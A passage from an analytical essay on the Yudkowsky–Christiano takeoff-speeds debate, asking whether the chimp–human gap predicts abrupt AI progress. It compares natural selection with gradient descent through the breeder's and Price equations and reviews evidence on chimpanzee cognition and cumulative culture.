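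Humans show that one modest change to an ape-like brain can bring wide generality, but this doesn't settle the order in which AI developers will find things. They may never build anything like an ape's brain, and they may find many valuable systems before they come across the equivalent change. Yudkowsky allowed for this. He wrote that since neither species evolved to be general, we should expect the curve of generality to look "at least somewhat different" when people optimise for it. His examples from the time were GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games. He considered both in a sense more general than an animal at a similar stage would be, but in a shallow way. He also found it very plausible that AI will first become general with a design less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain.

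Astral Codex Ten reads this as a partial concession. It complains that someone who wants to reason about how AI works, instead of by analogy, should stop returning to chimpanzees, and it concludes that the comparison deserves little weight. But Yudkowsky agreed only that the curve should change, not that it should become gradual. An early general AI might also have abilities that no early human had. He mentioned an AI that learns the rules of Go, plays against itself for a day and is then better than any person.

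### Is smoothness only a default?

Yudkowsky objects most sharply to where *Takeoff Speeds* places the burden of proof. He reads it as repeating "smooth outputs are default" throughout. In his paraphrase, the essay sets the human leap aside because it happened under different conditions, then goes back to expecting smoothness as though nothing needed explaining. He imagines an opposite essay that assumes fast takeoff and shows that each argument for a slow one might fail. He thinks a proper reply would state how much selection went in and how much ability came out in the human case, then show how the same curves combine to give a smooth result when people build AI.

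Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about Christiano's Bayesian limit on how much the gap should change anyone's view. He replies that theories that explain away the few awkward facts we have often don't have very good priors. If the changing-selection explanation had a prior of one in five, the gap could multiply the odds that intelligence is jumpy by up to five, raising a probability of 50 percent to 83 percent.

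The complaint is fair about one step. Evolution's different target is a reason to discount the leap, but the expectation of smooth progress needs its own support. Christiano supports it by claiming that a slightly worse version of a powerful technology comes earlier and does nearly as much. Yudkowsky denies that this usually happens. He asks which company had 95 percent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, or which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth of the transactions. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the machinery of the human brain, but they can't drive cars even at ten times the human accident rate.

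Christiano answered that his prediction was about what systems can do, and that he had no strong view about how much of a powerful system's technology its predecessors would contain. If an AI could set off runaway self-improvement within a day, he argued, then years earlier another AI could have done it within a month, and would have done so first. The Bitcoin example doesn't count against this prediction, because a half-finished set of ideas was never a slightly worse currency. To support the prediction, Christiano needs examples in which performance itself rose in small steps.

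He offered some a week later, when Christiano and Yudkowsky continued the argument with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels or genome sequencing, and thought Yudkowsky in effect expected something like nuclear weapons. He thought even the bomb was less abrupt than what Yudkowsky had in mind, since it took years and a noticeable share of American military spending. Yudkowsky replied that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. He preferred the example of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which either flew or didn't. Christiano pointed out that the aeroplane needed a great deal of improvement before it mattered.

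So there is some evidence for expecting smooth progress by default, though it comes from the history of technology, not from the comparison with chimpanzees. Astral Codex Ten compares forecasting AI progress to crossing a plateau that has sloped gently for a thousand miles. A traveller who has met three cliffs knows that cliffs exist, but would still want specific evidence before believing that the biggest one yet is a mile ahead. Yudkowsky thinks the hominids are such evidence, but whether they are depends on why the human rise came when it did.

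### Why not dinosaurs?

Yudkowsky doubts that a change in what selection favoured can alone explain why human intelligence appeared when it did. If intelligence grew with brain size and was reliably useful, he argued in the second discussion, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent long before any ape. A brain that takes 20 percent of one animal's energy would take only 2 percent from an animal that burns ten times as much. Elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, yet they never developed engineering. He also doesn't think the surroundings of early humans were unique in geological history, because much of what made those surroundings special came from our ancestors already being clever. He concludes that better neural algorithms had built up since the dinosaurs, and that these made extra neurons worth the energy they used.

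Christiano answered that humans differ from chimpanzees mostly in brain size, or at least through more of the same kind of change that primates were already undergoing. He thinks the pace changed largely because the niche changed. Brains grew faster and faster among both primates and birds, so whatever started the growth came well before chimpanzees and humans split. Chimpanzees are also unusually intelligent, and he argued that it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated causes had made first them and then humans so exceptional.

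Christiano suggested that elephants' large brains mostly serve to run large bodies, and that they may have far fewer synapses, the connections between neurons, than human brains do. He granted that the stupidity of large animals is modest evidence against his view. But he thought Yudkowsky's reasoning would also imply that primates should have evolved smaller, more efficient brains like those of birds, which get more intelligence out of less energy. Primates never did, so selection doesn't always make a change just because it would be easy and useful. Christiano expected that elephants would have produced a highly intelligent species within perhaps 100 million years and dinosaurs within several hundred million, but primates happened to get there first, slightly ahead of the birds.

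Cotra framed the disagreement as one about how strongly natural selection favoured intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence should be valuable in most niches, so its rarity shows that it was hard to achieve. Christiano thinks it was seldom worth much, in which case its rarity is little evidence of difficulty. Cotra asked whether anyone had calculated how long the human brain should have taken to evolve if size were the main factor, but nobody in the discussion had such a calculation.

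Cotra also pointed out that Yudkowsky had given reasons to think that neural algorithms improved between the dinosaurs and humans, but not that they improved greatly between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model doesn't require the later improvement in the same way, though he still expected many genes that affect brain circuits to have changed. If most of the improvement was already present in the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans, then it took tens of millions of years or more, and progress near the human level looks less abrupt.

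Neither side can treat the landscape and the target as fully separate here. If better algorithms made large brains worth having, then improving the algorithms changed what selection favoured. The cascade in Yudkowsky's 2008 post includes a similar step, in which politics increases the pressure to outwit rivals. He wrote there that natural selection hadn't sped up, which seems inconsistent with that step and with his later view that the pressure did rise. In terms of the formula, φ can shrink because a species has moved to a part of the landscape where technology and fitness point in similar directions. Selection may therefore have turned towards intelligence late, as Christiano says, because of something about the landscape, as Yudkowsky says.

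The three also discussed whether someone who extrapolates trends would have predicted the rise of humans. Yudkowsky thought that five million years ago, or even one million, such a person would have dismissed the idea that brains could outpace evolution, and that 20,000 years ago they would have noted how poorly handaxes compared with livers and wasp stings. Christiano disagreed, arguing that brains had been growing at a remarkable rate for millions of years and culture had been speeding up for hundreds of thousands, so by 20,000 years ago an observer could have expected something dramatic within tens of thousands of years. The Yudkowsky and Christiano chat contains a related argument that cultural change should overtake genetic change when the two are about equally fast, not only once cultural change is enormously faster. Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers in the same way.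 Yudkowsky asked when exactly in hominid history the two speeds had been equal, and doubted that anyone could measure this.

### A landscape with a threshold

In the earlier model of foraging and culture, selection puts 90 steps into foraging and then ten into culture, c, while a direct optimiser puts every step into culture. This time, technology equals c when c is below 5, and 100c when c is 5 or more.

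| Step | Culture under evolution | Technology under evolution | Culture if technology is the target | Technology if it is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 500 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 9,000 |
| 94 | 4 | 4 | 94 | 9,400 |
| 95 | 5 | 500 | 95 | 9,500 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

Evolution's record is again flat and then steep, but the direct optimiser no longer progresses smoothly and instead jumps from 4 to 500 at step 5. Aiming at technology from the start makes the jump happen 90 steps earlier, but it is just as abrupt.

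Someone who watched each of evolution's last ten steps could tell the two landscapes apart, because technology begins 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 on the earlier, smooth landscape and 1, 2, 3, 4, 500 on the one with a threshold. Someone who saw only steps 90 and 100 would see technology go from 0 to 100 on the smooth landscape and from 0 to 1,000 on the other, and couldn't distinguish the two without an agreed unit of technology. The hominid evidence is closer to the second situation. It covers a few species separated by a million years or more, with no scale for measuring what their minds could do, so it is consistent with either landscape.

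The table shows that extrapolating from AI can also mislead. The direct optimiser crosses the threshold long before step 50, so an observer who starts watching at that step sees technology rise by a steady 100 units per step and could easily conclude that the landscape has no threshold.

The jump at the threshold also depends on what other abilities are already in place. Evolution arrives with 90 units of foraging skill, and the direct optimiser arrives with none. Astral Codex Ten calls such unused potential an overhang, and compares it to a company that improves its products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions. Christiano expects few overhangs in AI, because developers who want useful products won't leave easy gains unused for long. That would limit the sudden gain at a threshold, but it wouldn't remove the threshold.

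Whether intelligence has such a threshold depends on how minds work. The best-known candidate for a mechanism is the nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky also discussed in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. Enrico Fermi built the first reactor from layers of graphite and uranium. One more layer could raise k, the number of new neutrons per neutron, from just below 1 to just above it. When k is 0.9994, each neutron leads to about 1,667 in total, counting itself, before the reaction dies out. By analogy, an AI slightly below some level might improve itself a little and stall, while one slightly above it would keep improving.

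Fermi, however, had calculated that his pile would cross the threshold between layers 56 and 57. Nobody has a comparable theory of minds, as commenters on the post noted at the time. Astral Codex Ten adds that a mind doesn't obviously lose discoveries the way a pile loses neutrons, so any AI that can consistently improve itself already counts as critical, however slowly it improves. The reactor shows that a smooth change in design can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, but it isn't evidence that such a change would happen near the level of human intelligence.

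### What pressure can and can't explain

Optimisation pressure drives both cases in the sense that neither apes nor AI systems would improve without it. In the formula, pressure sets the step length, s. If we know only that the pressure is steady, we can predict that both will improve, but not whether they will improve evenly or suddenly. That depends on how steep the gradient is, |∇T|, and how closely the target lines up with the ability in question, cos φ.

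Optimisation pressure affects the shape of progress only when the pressure itself changes. Christiano attributes part of the abrupt progress of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers used to work on. He told Yudkowsky that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research ever jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

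The hominid record shows only the product of the three factors. In 2013, Yudkowsky discussed a similar problem in economics, the Lucas critique. Economists had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose, while the US central bank was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that a relationship observed under one policy can't be trusted under another unless it reflects something deeper that the policy doesn't affect. Yudkowsky used this argument against people who extend today's economic trends into a world of much faster minds. It applies equally to the rise from apes to humans, which took place while fitness was the target. To project that trend onto AI, a forecaster would need to know how much of it came from the landscape.

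## How alike are natural selection and gradient descent?

The equation biologists use for one generation of selection has almost the same form as the one engineers use for one step of gradient descent. Under certain conditions, the two processes are provably equivalent. Real populations violate most of these conditions, and some of the violations affect how useful human evolution is for forecasting AI progress.

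### Two equations with the same form

Gradient descent changes a system's parameters θ by −η∇L(θ). If U is the system's score, so that a higher U means a lower error L, the step becomes

Δθ = η∇U.

The biological counterpart is the multivariate breeder's equation, which Russell Lande developed in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here z̄ lists the population's average for each trait, such as height or brain size, and Δz̄ is the change in those averages over one generation. The selection gradient, β, lists how much relative fitness (fitness divided by the population average) rises with each trait while the others stay the same. G is the genetic covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the traits' additive genetic variances, the part of the variation that offspring reliably inherit because it comes from genes whose effects simply add up. The other entries are covariances, which are positive when genes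 that raise one trait tend to raise another.

So β corresponds to ∇U, and G corresponds to η. Both equations multiply a slope by something that determines how far to move. But η is a single number that engineers choose, and it scales every direction equally, whereas G depends on the inherited variation in the population. A trait with no inherited variation won't evolve, however strongly selection favours it, and a trait that shares genes with a favoured one will change even if selection doesn't act on it directly. Strong selection also uses up variation, which mutation can take a long time to restore.

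### Putting a number on "barely overlapping"

Christiano's argument depends on the claim that the abilities chimpanzees evolved for barely overlap with those that technology needs. The breeder's equation makes this claim more precise. Suppose foraging skill and technological aptitude each have a genetic variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.1. If selection favours only foraging, with a strength of 0.5, then

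foraging changes by 1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5,
technology changes by 0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.05.

Now suppose selection begins to favour technological aptitude as well, also with a strength of 0.5. Each trait gains 1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 per generation. Technological aptitude rises eleven times as fast as before, although neither G nor the organism's design has changed. Ninety generations under the old conditions would add 4.5 units of aptitude, and the next ten under the new ones would add 5.5. Selection this strong is unrealistic, but the increase is elevenfold at any strength, as long as selection favours both traits equally.

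The increase depends heavily on the overlap:

| Covariance | Technology's gain when selection favours only foraging | Gain when it favours both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 2.1 |

Christiano's explanation therefore works only if the overlap is small. If half of the genetic variation were shared in this sense, a change of target would only triple the rate. If the covariance were negative, technological aptitude would decline until the environment began to favor it. Nobody can measure these covariances in the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

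Even after the change in this example, technological aptitude improves only about as fast as foraging skill did all along. A change of target can therefore make a neglected trait improve at evolution's usual pace, but it can explain an enormous gap in effects only if small gains in aptitude also have large consequences.

The same thing can happen outside biology. Suppose a network is learning two tasks whose gradients each have length 1 and whose inner product, a measure of how closely they align, is 0.1. With η = 0.5, a training step on the first task improves the first by about 0.5 and the second by about 0.05. A step on the sum of the two scores improves both by about 0.55. A graph of performance on the second task would show the same kind of break as in Shah's algebra example.

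### The Price equation and what it can't tell us

The breeder's equation relies on assumptions about inheritance. The Price equation, named after George Price, needs almost none:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

For each type of organism, z is its trait value, w is its relative fitness, and Δz is the difference in trait value between its offspring and itself. The first term measures how far the average shifts because some types leave more offspring, and the second measures changes between parents and offspring. Suppose half the dandelions in a lawn are 10 centimetres tall and half are 20, and the short ones leave three times as many offspring. Their relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5, so the first term moves the average from 15 centimetres to 12.5. If a wet spring makes every seedling grow 1 centimetre taller than its parent, the second term raises the average to 13.5.

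Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from this equation and arrives at a general formula for learning:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. Frank gets it by fitting a straight line to the fitness of the different types, and the slope of that line approaches an ordinary gradient as the types become more alike. The metric M rescales the step. The bias b covers changes that don't come from selection among types, such as momentum, which makes an algorithm keep moving in the direction of its recent steps. The last term, ξ, is random noise. Lande's equation is the case in which M is a covariance matrix, and simple gradient descent is the case in which M scales every direction by η and both b and ξ are zero. Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, adds momentum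 and adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

The formula is useful for comparing algorithms, but we can learn very little from it about how fast AI will improve. Bayesian updating and most other learning methods also fit it. Frank describes it as a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. If nearly every process that improves something has this form, the fact that two processes share it is weak evidence that they will also share a sudden leap.

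Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, proposes another broad category that includes both natural selection and the training of neural networks. A process belongs to it if a system varies at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each new state lasts about as long as the one before it. The process needs neither a population nor reproduction. Arthur's main example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters. Someone who tries one random combination per second would need about 10²⁵ years to open it. If each correct letter stays in place and the letters must be found in a fixed order, it takes about ten minutes. If they can be found in any order, Arthur's formula gives about a minute and a half. Keeping small improvements shortens the search enormously in both cases, but how long it takes still depends on which intermediate steps are possible.

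### When random mutation amounts to gradient descent

Random mutation and selection can follow a gradient that nobody calculates. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a program that makes small random changes to all the parameters of a single neural network at each step. The program keeps the changes if the error falls. If the error rises, it sometimes still keeps them, but larger increases make this less likely. Averaged over many runs, the network's parameters change as they would under gradient descent, while individual runs vary randomly around that path. The match is exact only as the mutations shrink towards zero, but simulations showed that it holds approximately for mutations of ordinary size. It doesn't extend to more elaborate schemes, such as those that alter the network's wiring.

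*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a population genetics model that assumes organisms with one copy of each gene, strong selection, and mutations so rare that each can spread on its own merits before the next one arrives. The corresponding algorithm tries many random changes and keeps the best. On average, it approaches stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, but only if the landscape is smooth, the steps are tiny and the population grows without limit.

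The last condition is hard to meet. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random mutation points within a given angle of the best direction. For an angle of 60 degrees, the chance is 25 percent with three parameters, 6 percent with ten, and about 1 in 20 million with a hundred. Large language models have billions of parameters.

Evolution strategies are algorithms that create many slightly altered copies of a model, score each one, and move the original towards the alterations that scored well, so they don't rely on one lucky mutation. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that this follows the gradient of a smoothed landscape, in which each point's score is averaged over its surroundings. They prove that, for a broad class of objectives, the update approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters d grows,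 provided the mutations shrink faster than 1/√d. If the mutations shrink more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even on some smooth landscapes.

They also trained a small language model from scratch this way, with populations of up to 1,048,576. It reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a different kind of network they trained with stochastic gradient descent. This shows that evolution strategies can train a language model, but not that they are the better method, because the networks differed.

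Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, asks the reverse question, namely when a gradient method counts as a faithful simulation of evolution. Grimmer's answer has four main conditions:

- Organisms reproduce asexually.
- An organism's fitness doesn't depend on what the rest of the population is like.
- The variation that the simulation tracks is small compared with the scale on which the landscape curves.
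- The algorithm adds random noise of a specific size, which depends on the mutation rate and on how the learning rate is changing.

Grimmer counts stochastic gradient descent as similar to natural selection if it has the right noise, but excludes Adam unless its momentum is changed. Grimmer also criticises the earlier approach of Whitelam and colleagues for borrowing its noise from the physics of heat, and Frank's for using a formula that can label the parts of an algorithm without showing which biological mechanism would produce them.

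These results partly support the critics' landscape argument. If natural selection and gradient descent have the same landscape and target, the difference in mechanism alone is no reason to expect smoother progress from AI.

### What the equivalences leave out

The largest practical difference is how much information each step uses. An organism's whole life contributes little more to selection than a count of its offspring, whereas a gradient shows how every parameter affects the score. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist says that fitness is a sparse signal, while developers can train a network on billions of examples of what they want. The dialogue is about whether AI will have the goals its makers intend, but the difference also affects speed. On a straight slope with n parameters, a random step gains or loses roughly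 1/√n as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, or about a thousandth as much with a million parameters.

The disadvantage can be much smaller in practice. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters using populations of only 30 and a single score for each complete answer. The task was to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a given set of numbers. The accuracy of one model with three billion parameters rose from 10 to 60.5 percent, while the best reinforcement learning method they tried reached 32.5 percent. Earlier training had already taught the model a great deal, and probably left many directions in which changing its parameters would improve it.

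Richer information should make AI improve faster than evolution did, both where progress is gradual and where it is rapid. A rise in ability that took evolution a million years could take AI months, but that rise may or may not be a break from AI's own earlier trend.

Random drift is change in a population that comes from chance, for example when a fire kills the few deer with a useful mutation. Drift can also change a lineage when selection favors no particular direction. Grimmer illustrates this with a maze whose corridors are all equally fit and whose walls are deadly. A single lineage wanders until it happens to find the exit, and only then starts to gain fitness. The record would show a long pause followed by a rise. Gradient descent can also stall where the loss barely changes, and its small batches of examples add noise, so drift isn't a clear difference between the two processes.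 If evolution did spend a long time wandering before the hominids, and AI developers can avoid such pauses, this slightly weakens the case for an equally abrupt rise in AI.

Recombination, the mixing of parents' genes in sexual reproduction, can bring together useful mutations that arose in different individuals. It can also break up sets of genes that work only in combination. The biologist Sewall Wright thought such sets needed small, isolated populations to protect them. Training keeps all of a network's parameters together from one step to the next, so it may more easily preserve an ability that needs many parts at once. But two separately trained networks can't combine what they have learned as easily as two parents can combine their genes. The first difference favors training and the second favors evolution, so recombination doesn't show which process has the advantage overall.

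The traits that natural selection favors also change as the environment and rivals change, which is the main point of Christiano's reply. Kucharavy and colleagues describe a view of evolution as short bursts of adaptation after the environment changes, with little happening in between. A training objective usually stays the same for a whole stage of training. This makes an abrupt change in AI less likely than one would expect from the hominid record, at least for abilities developers already aim for. The exceptions are when developers switch objectives or train systems against each other, so that one system's progress changes what the other has to learn.

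### Outer and inner algorithms

The two processes also produce different things. The human genome has about three billion letters, which can hold at most six billion bits, while the brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so genes can't specify each one. Instead, they specify a brain that learns, and experience determines much of the rest. As *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out, evolution shapes the general design of an organism, whereas a training run produces an actual AI.

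Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes natural selection and gradient descent as outer algorithms that search for an inner algorithm and edit it. When gradient descent trains a network to play a video game, the inner algorithm is the trained player. In human evolution, it was the brain, which could keep learning on its own.

In 2021 Byrnes argued that people will probably write AGI's learning algorithm themselves and leave only a limited role, such as tuning its settings, to automated search. He thinks this is more likely than an automated search finding a generally intelligent inner algorithm, as evolution did. People have mostly designed learning algorithms by hand so far, and a search like evolution's would take a great deal of computation, because it might have to run something like a whole lifetime of learning to judge each candidate. On his view, training an AI corresponds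 to the learning a person does in one lifetime, and the work of AI researchers corresponds to evolution.

The equations compare natural selection with gradient descent within a single training run, but a forecast of AI progress covers many systems over many years, with different designs and budgets. If Byrnes is right, the hominid record is evidence about what happens when a learner's design improves, which in AI corresponds to new architectures and training methods. Researchers can change these in large jumps, which none of the equivalence results cover.

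Whether better learning leads to an abrupt jump depends on how learning accumulates. If a brain learns at a constant rate, learning 20 percent faster leaves it knowing 20 percent more. If what it already knows helps it learn, so that its knowledge grows like e^(rt), the gain can be much larger. For example, if rt reaches 5 by adulthood, the brain multiplies its initial knowledge by about 148. Raising r by 20 percent increases that multiple to about 403, or 2.7 times as much. The gap between genome and brain therefore makes abrupt change more likely if learning compounds in this way, but doesn't settle the question otherwise.

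AI training differs here too, because it stores what a model learns in parameters that developers can copy and keep improving, whereas much of what a brain learns is lost at death. Large language models also fit Byrnes's distinction only partly. People write the training algorithm, as he expected, but the trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In that sense gradient descent, like evolution, has produced a learner. A sudden improvement could come from the researchers' design, from the training run or from the way the finished model learns.

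## Were chimpanzees selected for the skills behind human success?

Christiano's reply to the chimp–human gap argument depends on the claim that natural selection hardly favoured technology, science or culture in our ape ancestors. Nobody can measure selection on animals that died millions of years ago, but researchers have studied which abilities separate living apes from humans, whether chimpanzees learn skills from one another, and when our ancestors' brains grew.

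### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who were old enough to talk but had had no schooling. The children should have led by similar margins on every kind of task if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, but mainly on social tasks if humans evolved special skills for learning from other people.

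On physical tasks, such as tracking hidden rewards and comparing quantities, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right and orangutans 59 percent. On social tasks the children got 74 percent right, the chimpanzees 36 percent and the orangutans 33 percent. Some of the individual tasks show a much larger contrast:

| Task (percent correct) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
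| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Telling which tool will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Combining quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |

These results fit Christiano's argument fairly well. The children were no better than chimpanzees at handling objects and much worse at using a stick, but they already learned far more from watching others. Selection for skilled foraging could therefore have continued for a long time without producing the ability that most clearly sets the children apart. Herrmann and colleagues also mention that dogs, which have in effect been selected for life with humans, do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones.

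But the tests can't show why chimpanzees copy so poorly. Selection may never have favoured copying in their ancestors, or it may have favoured copying and failed to produce it. Herrmann and colleagues also raise the possibility that humans specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children beat both ape species on the three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting. This explanation would be closer to Yudkowsky's view that one change to an ape-like brain made many abilities possible at once.

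The scores also call for caution because humans designed and ran the tests, and the demonstration task had only three trials per participant. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that they performed largely like apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result. A chimpanzee has about four times as many neurons as a macaque, so the tests probably miss much of what the extra neurons do. Equal scores on the physical tasks are therefore weak evidence that toddlers and chimpanzees think equally well about objects.

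### Do chimpanzees build on each other's discoveries?

Most human technology depends on cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Some researchers think apes have no cumulative culture because they never copy know-how. Under this "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, a young chimpanzee may notice where others are feeding and what they are handling, but it works out the technique for itself. A group's traditions could then include only what a single chimpanzee can invent.

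van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this at a sanctuary in Zambia. They gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, a box that worked like a vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer close. Nobody solved it in three months, although about 75 balls lay nearby and the chimpanzees were keen enough to break the lid off once in each group.

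The researchers then trained one female from each group, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch. Within two months, 14 more chimpanzees had learned the trick, each after seeing it done at least nine times. By the researchers' most cautious estimate, ten observations made an average female learn about 5.6 times as fast as she would have alone.

So chimpanzees can learn a skill from others that they apparently can't invent. But they learn slowly and unevenly, and one chimpanzee, Renate, watched 406 successful attempts without ever succeeding. The experiment also doesn't show whether the learners copied the actions or picked up simpler cues about the ball and the drawer.

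Evidence from the wild is harder to interpret. The strongest recent case for cumulative culture comes from Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues, who combined genetic data with records of foraging behaviour at 35 sites across Africa. Young females move between communities, so genes can show which communities exchanged members in the past. The University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* reports that techniques using several tools in sequence were the most strongly associated with these old links. In the Congo region, for example, chimpanzees dig down to a termite nest with a strong stick and then fish for termites with a stem whose end they have chewed into a brush.

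If chimpanzees often reinvented such toolsets, the toolsets should turn up regardless of past contact between populations. Sites with a full toolset also tended to have old links to sites with only its simpler components, as expected if chimpanzees had added steps to existing techniques. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024) concludes that chimpanzees have had "a few instances" of cumulative culture. The evidence is indirect because sticks and stems rot, leaving no earlier versions to dig up.

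The best evidence against cumulative culture in chimpanzees comes from captive animals. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, a 2020 review, describes captive chimpanzees that reinvented many wild techniques without seeing them demonstrated. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, a 2023 experiment, four chimpanzees failed to pick up the skill under six kinds of social learning, though four animals are too few to establish a limit for the species.

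Failures in the wild are ambiguous too. As van Leeuwen and colleagues recount, wild chimpanzees that had never cracked nuts didn't start when researchers provided nuts and stones for more than a year. The researchers took this as a sign that chimpanzees have to learn nut-cracking from others, but critics replied that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts. Motivation seems to matter. In *Variation in cultural attitude, knowledge and individual motivational factors impact engagement*, Mannion, Ndora and colleagues (2026) found that three Ugandan chimpanzee communities differed in how they engaged with an artificial beehive.

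In *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, Kalan and Tennie (2026) write from opposite sides of this dispute. One has worked mainly with wild apes and the other with captive ones. They agree that apes have culture, and say the argument is now about how apes copy and what kinds of culture result.

Learning from others also seems to matter in ordinary chimpanzee life, where selection could act on it. Slania, Gómez-Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous*, followed 28 wild chimpanzees in Uganda for about 1,100 hours and recorded when one closely watched another. The young watched feeding, grooming and other everyday activities. They watched most when the food was rare or took several steps to prepare. This interest peaked at about age five and had disappeared by adulthood. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan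 species*, found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos solved problems better than Bornean orangutans, which are less sociable in the wild. Forss and colleagues think the more sociable species experienced stronger selection for learning.

This counts against the most extreme version of Christiano's premise, that apes were not selected for culture at all. It is compatible with his actual claim of a slight overlap, because learning which fruit to eat is very different from improving on the last generation's tools. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, and in that time humans went from bronze tools to spacecraft.

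### Three explanations for the missing culture

Why has no other animal developed anything like human culture? In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo separates general cognitive skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He thinks chimpanzees are fairly good at the first two and seriously lack the third. Even parrots, which can form words, have nothing like a simple language. Ngo considers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

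- **Not useful (40 percent).** Advanced cultural skills do little for a species whose other skills are below the human level.
- **Not selected (45 percent).** Such skills would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour them.
- **Too complex (15 percent).** Such skills are too hard to evolve without human-level skills of other kinds.

The view that chimpanzees were not selected for these skills fits Christiano's argument best. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, so it faces the same obstacle as teaching, and speakers may also lie. Ngo finds it plausible that people could breed useful cultural skills into chimpanzees within a few thousand years if they selected hard enough.

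He still has doubts about this explanation. Many kinds of altruism have overcome the same obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives, and chimpanzees do help each other in other ways. It would be odd if early forms of culture were even more useful and still never appeared. In the experiment with the ball and drawer, the learners only needed to be allowed to watch, so better copying would have benefited the copier without any generosity from the demonstrator. The problem of trust therefore explains the absence of language and teaching better than it explains poor imitation.

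If the skills behind human success were too complex for chimpanzees to evolve directly, a leap in AI is more likely. Human infants learn language with remarkable ease, but if this ability depended on earlier selection for general cognitive skills, chimpanzees may have had no quick way to evolve it. Similarly, even an AI developer who aimed for an important ability from the beginning could make little progress for years, then advance quickly once the prerequisites were in place.

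"Not useful" is harder to assign to a side. It supports Christiano's account of the past, since selection does not favour a skill that brings no benefit. But Ngo counts it as evidence for a leap, because the benefit of culture would then rise abruptly as other skills improved, regardless of what was doing the optimising. He gives the explanations that favour a leap a combined probability of 55 percent, but he calls his numbers "very very rough estimates", so the small majority means little.

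Ngo also looked for other cases in which evolution missed something important for a long time. The appearance of multicellular life and the rapid diversification of animals in the Cambrian might qualify. He thought two smaller examples, invasive species and extravagant mating displays, were better described as changes in what selection favoured than as sudden improvements at the same task. So biology contains changes of the kind Christiano describes, whether or not human culture was one of them.

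### Why small gains in copying can matter so much

Ngo's main reason for taking "not useful" seriously is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose an ape invents a skill and one pupil learns it with probability p, then passes it on to another pupil with the same probability, and so on. Counting the inventor, the expected number of apes who ever hold the skill is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p).

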